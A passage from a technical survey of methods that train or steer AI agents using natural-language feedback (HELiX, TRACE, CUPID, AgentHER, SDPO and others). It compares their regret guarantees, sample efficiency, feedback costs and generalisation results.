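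One published hypothesis in Battleship involves a two-cell ship, although the game described in the paper has ships of three, four and five cells. The model still gave the matching shot a score of 1.0, because the score measures whether an action suits the hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is plausible. This error was probably not typical, since the researchers checked ten games by hand and judged that the hypotheses included the true one at about 96% of steps. A set of only three hypotheses could hardly have contained the exact position of every ship, so the researchers presumably counted less specific hypotheses as true.

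The experiments on the two games don't compare critiques with rewards, because every agent receives the same feedback about hits, misses and neighbouring mines. They are evidence for HELiX's way of choosing actions, but the exponential advantage of critiques remains a result about the mathematical model.

### What the dimension leaves out

A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees that HELiX can learn efficiently, but a large one doesn't mean that a problem is hard. Suppose the feedback is "bring the red key" whatever the agent does, and never reveals what the other keys are worth. The agent can then bring the green key any number of times without learning its value, so the dimension is infinite. HELiX still solves this trivial problem after one comment, because the red key is best under every remaining hypothesis.

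The dimension measures how hard it is to learn all the rewards, but an agent only needs to find a good action. Xu and colleagues leave open how to derive a lower bound on regret from the dimension. They suggest instead measuring how much information the feedback contains about the best action.

### Testing a comment before trusting it

HELiX's hypotheses describe the whole task, whereas *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) breaks the task into separate requirements, such as "a comedy" or "from the 1990s". Its algorithm, TRACE, tests one new requirement at a time by making several recommendations that meet it, and adopts the requirement only if no comment contradicts it. A comment like "I wanted something from the 90s" therefore affects what TRACE tests next, but isn't immediately adopted as a requirement.

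If the comments can only contradict a requirement, TRACE has to guess what to test, and the number of tests grows with H, the number of possible requirements. If the comments name missing requirements, the number of tests grows with K/p instead, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance of extracting a missing one from an informative comment. This second result also assumes that TRACE never extracts a false requirement.

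Because of the constants, with three true requirements, a 5% chance of failure and p = 1, the second guarantee is better only if there are more than about 100 possible requirements. In practice, naming requirements helped even with fewer. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 60 possible requirements, TRACE succeeded 99% of the time after an average of 18 tests when the feedback named requirements, and 74% of the time after 51 tests when the feedback could only contradict.

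TRACE was also robust to misread comments. When half of the extracted requirements in a film recommendation task were replaced with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted requirements immediately. But a rule-based program was checking for contradictions. When a language model did this instead, the success rate of the version without named requirements fell from 57% to 21%, counting any successful recommendation during the run. HELiX may have the same weakness, since it also relies on a language model to recognise which hypotheses fit the feedback.

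TRACE's guarantees concern the final recommendation, so they don't limit the regret along the way.

### Comments that mislead

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* by Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) analyses regret when comments are misleading. CUPID helps a user choose one language model from a large pool. In each round, the user compares answers from two models and can add a comment such as "I need a cheaper model". Another language model selects the models in the pool that fit the comment, and CUPID adds a bonus to their scores. The scores also include an allowance for uncertainty, as in other optimistic algorithms.

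Leaving out uncertainty about the user's goals, the regret in a round is at most

max(0, w − κ),

where w is the width of the uncertainty about the chosen model. κ is the best model's bonus minus the largest bonus of any other model. If w is 0.3, a helpful comment with κ = 0.2 lowers the limit to 0.1, and a misleading one with κ = −0.2 raises it to 0.5.

A misleading comment therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound rather than multiplying it. But if every comment misleads by 0.2, together they add 200 to the bound over 1,000 rounds, and the average regret per round may not approach zero.

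A helpful comment may also leave the bound unchanged. Every model that fits a comment gets the same bonus, so κ is positive only if the best model is the only one that fits. If "cheaper" applies to the best model and five others, κ is 0, though the comment could still help in practice by steering CUPID away from the models it doesn't fit.

In tests with simulated users, CUPID found a suitable model in every run, with or without comments. The comments reduced the average number of rounds from 4.2 to 2.2 in one set-up and made no difference in another. In a separate test with hostile, repetitive or meaningless comments, the models it chose scored about 79 out of 100 on competition mathematics, compared with 72 and 59 for two baselines. The other evidence in CUPID's score apparently limited the harm from these comments over ten rounds.

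### Actions that change later feedback

HELiX treats a whole attempt as one action and assumes that the same action always has the same value. Xu and colleagues extend the analysis to tasks where each round has a new context, but not to agents whose actions affect later rounds. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* gives guarantees for multi-step tasks, but it treats feedback only as a clue to the hidden reward, so the guarantees don't capture the advantage of a critique that also contains a correction.

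Tayal and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that learning from verbal feedback lacks formal guarantees. HELiX and LORIL do have guarantees, but neither covers an agent like Reflexion, whose notes affect the feedback it gets later. Tayal and colleagues suggest treating the critic as a source with a known error rate, which researchers could estimate on benchmarks and use to calculate how many attempts an agent needs.

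Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, study agents of this kind directly. They compare the agent with other complete procedures, each of which continues from the situations its own actions create. For example, if the agent locks itself out of a room, the comparison includes a procedure that left the door open.

The bound adds up several sources of loss, including useful policies the agent hasn't written yet, time spent on reflection instead of tasks, and errors in carrying out a stored policy. If each of these grows more slowly than the number of tasks, the average regret shrinks to zero or below. The proof assistant Lean has checked all 13 results, but they depend on the agent's reflections reliably producing policies it can use. The proof also compares the agent with a reference algorithm that learns from numerical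 scores, so it doesn't establish what an agent can achieve from words alone.

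## Sample efficiency and generalisation across the cases

SDPO matched GRPO with a quarter as many answers, LfH did so with a fifth as many robot attempts, and the GEPA paper reports up to 35 times fewer attempts. These ratios can't be ranked against each other because the methods were measured in different units, from different baselines and on different tests. In the table, "comment learner" means the pragmatic program by Sumers and colleagues, which turns a person's comments into a reward function.

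| Method | What is relabelled or said | Who supplies it | Do weights change? | One sample | Baseline | Gain | What was new in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER | Goal becomes a state the arm reached | Program | Yes | One-second attempt | DDPG | Solves three tasks instead of none | Target positions |
| AgentHER | New prompt for a failed attempt | Two language models | Yes | Successful attempt | Training on successes | Same result from half the successes | 200 web tasks |
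| LfH | New instruction for a group of attempts | Vision-language model | Yes | Robot attempt | GRPO | 384 attempts instead of 1,920 | No new tasks |
| LORIL | Description of the response | Simulated teacher | Yes | Round | Next best of three simpler agents | 4.8% and 12.3% less regret | Nothing, since every round counts |
| ECHO | Plan for another goal | The agent's own model | No | Request | ReAct | 80% more reward | Requests in the same grid world |
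| GEPA | Critique of the attempt | Program and language model | No | Attempt | GRPO | About 6 points more from a sixth of the attempts | Questions |
| FCP | Critique becomes the goal | GPT-5-nano | Yes | Answer | GRPO | 0.3 points on mathematics | Questions |
| RLTF | Critique of the first answer | 235B model | Yes | No count, only final scores | GRPO | 88.0% instead of 37.3% on one puzzle | Problems, with no critique |
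| SDPO | Error messages and correct attempts | Program | Yes | Answer, or hour of training | GRPO | Same accuracy from a quarter of the answers | Apparently only half of the unit tests |
| Comment learner | Comments become reward weights | Human teachers | Only the reward's | Game level | Literal learner | 42.8% of the best score instead of 34.7% | Layouts |
| HELiX | Feedback on each move | Game | No | Move | One hypothesis per move | More reward in two games | Nothing, since every move counts |

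### What counts as a sample

The samples differ greatly in size. One HER attempt is a second of simulated arm movement. One ECHO request can take 64 steps, so the 160 requests in the grid-world test by Hu and colleagues could need up to 10,240 calls to the language model.

AgentHER's saving looks much smaller if failed attempts are counted too. Ding counts only the successful ones, which fell from 500 to 250. If the method still used all 3,000 failed attempts, the total fell only from 3,500 to 3,250, or by 7%.

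Hübotter and colleagues measure some of their results in hours of training. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO's best score on tool use was 56.4% within the first hour and 68.5% within five, so a comparison in hours depends heavily on when it ends. It also depends on the hardware and on how each method uses its data. One GRPO baseline updates the model four times on each batch of answers, while SDPO updates it once. The efficiency ratio between the same two training runs could therefore differ depending on whether it is calculated from answers, updates or hours.

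A ratio also means little if the baseline never improves, as with GRPO on the task behind GEPA's 35-fold figure.

### How a fourfold saving can disappear

Many of these counts leave out the feedback provider. Suppose GRPO needs 4,000 attempts to reach a certain accuracy, and a method that uses critiques needs only 1,000. If each critique takes as much computing as three attempts, the total cost is

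1,000 × (1 + 3) = 4,000 attempts' worth of computing,

and the saving is gone. If the agent also writes a revised answer after each critique, and the 1,000 didn't include those, the total is 5,000 and the method is more expensive than GRPO.

More generally, if a method needs s times fewer attempts, a share f of its attempts get a critique, and each critique costs as much as c attempts, the real saving is

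s / (1 + f · c).

With s = 4 and c = 3, critiquing only the half of the attempts that fail gives a saving of 4/2.5 = 1.6.

Three attempts' worth of compute is a realistic estimate for one critique. In the RLTF experiments by Song and colleagues, the learner has 8 billion parameters, and the critic uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Writing a critique as long as the answer therefore takes about 22/8 = 2.75 times as much compute as writing the answer, not counting the compute needed to read the question and the answer. A shorter critique would take less. SDPO's error messages take almost no extra compute, because the program has to run anyway.

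The calculation is different on a physical robot, where an attempt takes time, wears out parts and may need someone to put the objects back. A call to a vision-language model adds little by comparison, so LfH would probably keep most of its saving.

Ding gives an unusually full account of costs. AgentHER makes 4.27 model calls per failure, or about 6 per accepted prompt, and spends $2.98 on 3,000 failures. The audit puts the cost of then training the 7B model at $4.20, which would make relabelling 42% of the total. But the audit's figures for training (4.4 hours on eight processors at $1.05 an hour each) give about $37, which would make relabelling only about 7%. Neither total includes the cost of making the original attempts.

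Tayal and colleagues list the amount of computation and the quality of feedback as the main challenges for methods that use feedback at run time. A larger critic usually gives better feedback but needs more computation.

### Changing the feedback while keeping the task

Comparisons between papers can't isolate the effect of feedback because the tasks and models also differ. Comparing agents that receive different feedback on the same task is a cleaner test.

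LLF-Bench, which Cheng and colleagues built in 2023, has eight sets of problems, including writing poems with a fixed number of syllables, recommending films, parking a car and moving objects with a robot arm. Researchers can switch five kinds of feedback on or off: the reward stated in words, explanations of good past actions, explanations of bad ones, suggestions of what to do next, and suggestions of what to avoid.

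LLF-Bench has about 4 to 20 wordings of each instruction and each kind of feedback, to stop agents from succeeding by memorising a phrase. It can also change the problem itself, for example by changing how the rooms in a maze connect. Cheng and colleagues presented the benchmark as a platform for such comparisons and did not rank agents on it.

Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a comparison of this kind in four simulated environments. Two involve household tasks, one involves delivering a message while avoiding enemies, and one uses a robot arm. The agents were versions of Decision Transformer, which learns from stored attempts. A second program that could already do each task supplied the comments. It judged the agent's last move in hindsight comments, such as "You seem to be heading away from the right route," and told the agent what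 to do next in foresight comments.

| Language in training | Average performance |
|---|---|
| None | 37.95% |
| Hindsight and foresight, in fixed templates | 47.81% |
| Hindsight and foresight, in varied wordings by GPT-4 | 57.95% |

Agents trained on both kinds of comment generally did better than agents trained on only one. Language helped most on tasks of medium difficulty and did little for very easy or very hard ones.

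The 20-point gain overstates what the agents learned on their own, because GPT-4 kept commenting during the test. GPT-4 could see the true state of the environment and comments based on the expert program's moves, so its advice could amount to a demonstration in words. When Xi and colleagues removed these comments, the agent trained with varied language did about as well as the one trained without language, and better in some environments. It also stayed at about that level when the comments were misleading. More frequent comments steadily raised its score.

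The 10-point gain from varied wording calls for similar caution, because the test comments used GPT-4's wording, which agents trained on fixed templates had never seen. The gain may come largely from understanding the test comments better, and less from learning the task better.

More recent studies use language models as the learners. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model writes and revises a program that controls every player in games where selfish play can hurt the group. After each version, the model receives either the average reward alone or the reward along with measures such as equality and a definition of each. In both cases, the only goal stated in the prompt is to maximise reward. The richer feedback adds both numbers and words, so this design can test whether more information helps, but not whether words work better than numbers.

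Song and colleagues isolate the effect of the words more cleanly by comparing full critiques with bare verdicts. The critiques helped RLTF's self-distillation, but they made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves when ordinary GRPO was used to train on both answers. An informative critique is therefore of little use unless the training method carries its benefit over to the first answer.

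In the MulFeRL experiments, Li and colleagues kept the source of the critiques fixed and varied the method. They gave SDPO the same training questions, group size and number of training steps as the other feedback-based baselines. MulFeRL also makes new attempts after each critique, so part of its lead over SDPO may come from these extra attempts.

### Relabelling compared with critiques

Ding compared relabelling with several methods that learn from the agent's own reflections, including ExpeL, which extracts general rules from past successes and failures. The table shows success rates on the 200 held-out WebArena tasks.

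| Method | Weights change? | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | No | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| Reflexion | No | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| ExpeL | No | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Eight relabelled examples in the prompt | No | 28.4% | – |
| ECHO, adapted to train the weights | Yes | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| AgentHER | Yes | 29.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-4o with eight relabelled examples came within 1.5 points of full AgentHER training, so most of the benefit of relabelling was available without changing the weights. It also beat Reflexion by 10 points, and by 9.4 points on ToolBench.

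This doesn't show that relabelling is better than critiques in general. The pipeline selected the eight examples most similar to the task from thousands of relabelled attempts. Reflexion had only the agent's own notes, with no information from an outside critic. Ding includes Reflexion and ExpeL only for reference. Ding also adapted ECHO from a method for writing memories into one for producing training data.

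When Hu and colleagues compared ECHO with Reflexion directly, each method did better on one of the two tasks. The fairest comparison would give a relabelling method and an informed outside critic the same failed attempts and an equal budget, but none of these studies does this.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Papers often report that a method generalises, but this can mean that it works with new goals, new wordings or new tasks, or without feedback. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others.

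HER and GCSL test agents on new goals. For example, an agent that has learned to push a box to many positions must push it to a new one, in the same environment and with the same kind of object. ECHO's grid-world test has fewer new goals than it may seem to, because most requests repeat an earlier one.

Few studies test agents on new wordings. Chan and colleagues tested unseen instructions, but these only combined familiar words in new ways. Xi and colleagues tested agents on language written by GPT-4, and those trained on fixed templates did worse than those trained on varied language. The main experiments with RLTF, SDPO and FCP don't isolate the ability to handle new wordings.

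There is more evidence on generalisation to new tasks. AgentHER's gains on WebArena came on tasks the model had not practised. A model trained with AgentHER on WebArena also scored 9.5 points higher on ToolBench, which has entirely different tools, than a model trained only on successes. Ding suggests that the model learned to plan. Some of the gain may instead come from more practice at writing valid actions, as with the random prompts on WebArena.

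Song and colleagues trained a model to write stories, then tested it on WritingBench, which includes many other kinds of writing. On WritingBench, RLTF's self-distillation beat GRPO by about 0.8 points out of 10, compared with about 2 points on stories, so only part of the advantage carried over. Learned prompts can transfer worse, as GEPA's did on Terminal-Bench.

Xi and colleagues also gave their agents 5, 10 or 20 examples of a new task. Agents that had trained with both kinds of comment did about as well with 5 or 10 examples as the others did with 20. But the examples included both kinds of comment for every agent, so agents that already understood such comments had an advantage even if they knew no more about the task.

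RLTF, SDPO and MulFeRL all test whether a model can manage without feedback, since critiques are given only during training. Agents trained on relabelled attempts don't need feedback after training either. ECHO and GEPA need no new critiques, but the agent still has to read ECHO's stored plans or GEPA's longer prompt. FCP needs a request for praise in its prompt. HELiX doesn't separate learning from use, because it needs the feedback from each move to choose the next one.

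### The two regret theories side by side

LORIL and HELiX come with proofs that limit regret, but the proofs are about different problems.

| | LORIL | HELiX |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A description of its response | Feedback in words on its action |
| Hidden reward | The chance that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction | The reward under the true hypothesis |
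| What the agent must already know | A numerical summary of every possible response | The rewards under each hypothesis, and how to check a hypothesis against feedback |
| What else must hold | The true teacher is among the candidate models | The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the feedback is unbiased |
| Growth of regret over T rounds | √T | T^(3/4), or √T for some kinds of verifier |
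| What else the bound depends on | Length of the summary and number of candidate models | Transfer eluder dimension and number of distinguishable hypotheses |
| Lower bound | Regret must grow with the number of responses if the problem has no special structure | None based on the transfer eluder dimension |

LORIL's regret measures how well the agent matches the teacher's choice of words, while HELiX's measures a reward that the feedback may reflect only indirectly, so LORIL's √T rate doesn't make it the better algorithm. LORIL's assumptions better suit a robot with a good pretrained model of its own movements, while HELiX's better suit a language model that can detect when a comment contradicts a guess.

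Neither theory covers training a large network. LORIL has to find the best of all candidate models and then the best of all possible responses, and HELiX has to search every hypothesis that remains. Training a network adjusts its current weights a little at a time, with no guarantee of finding the best ones. Both proofs also rely on optimism, whereas GRPO, RLTF and SDPO sample answers from the current model.

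LORIL's summary of each response must also stay fixed, whereas training changes a network's internal representations. Misra and colleagues leave a proof for an unknown summary to future work, but suggest that it could use measures such as the eluder dimension, which Xu and colleagues later adapted for HELiX. Xu and colleagues describe their framework as a theory of learning in context. The agent updates its beliefs about the hypotheses as feedback arrives, but its weights stay the same.

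The size of modern networks is also a problem for LORIL's bound. Suppose the part that the agent learns is a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters. The natural logarithm of the number of candidate models is then about 89 billion. Even if 10 numbers were enough to summarise each response, the bound, ignoring constants, would fall below the maximum possible loss only after about 900 billion rounds. By comparison, the longer RL run on CodeIO used about 280,000 attempts.
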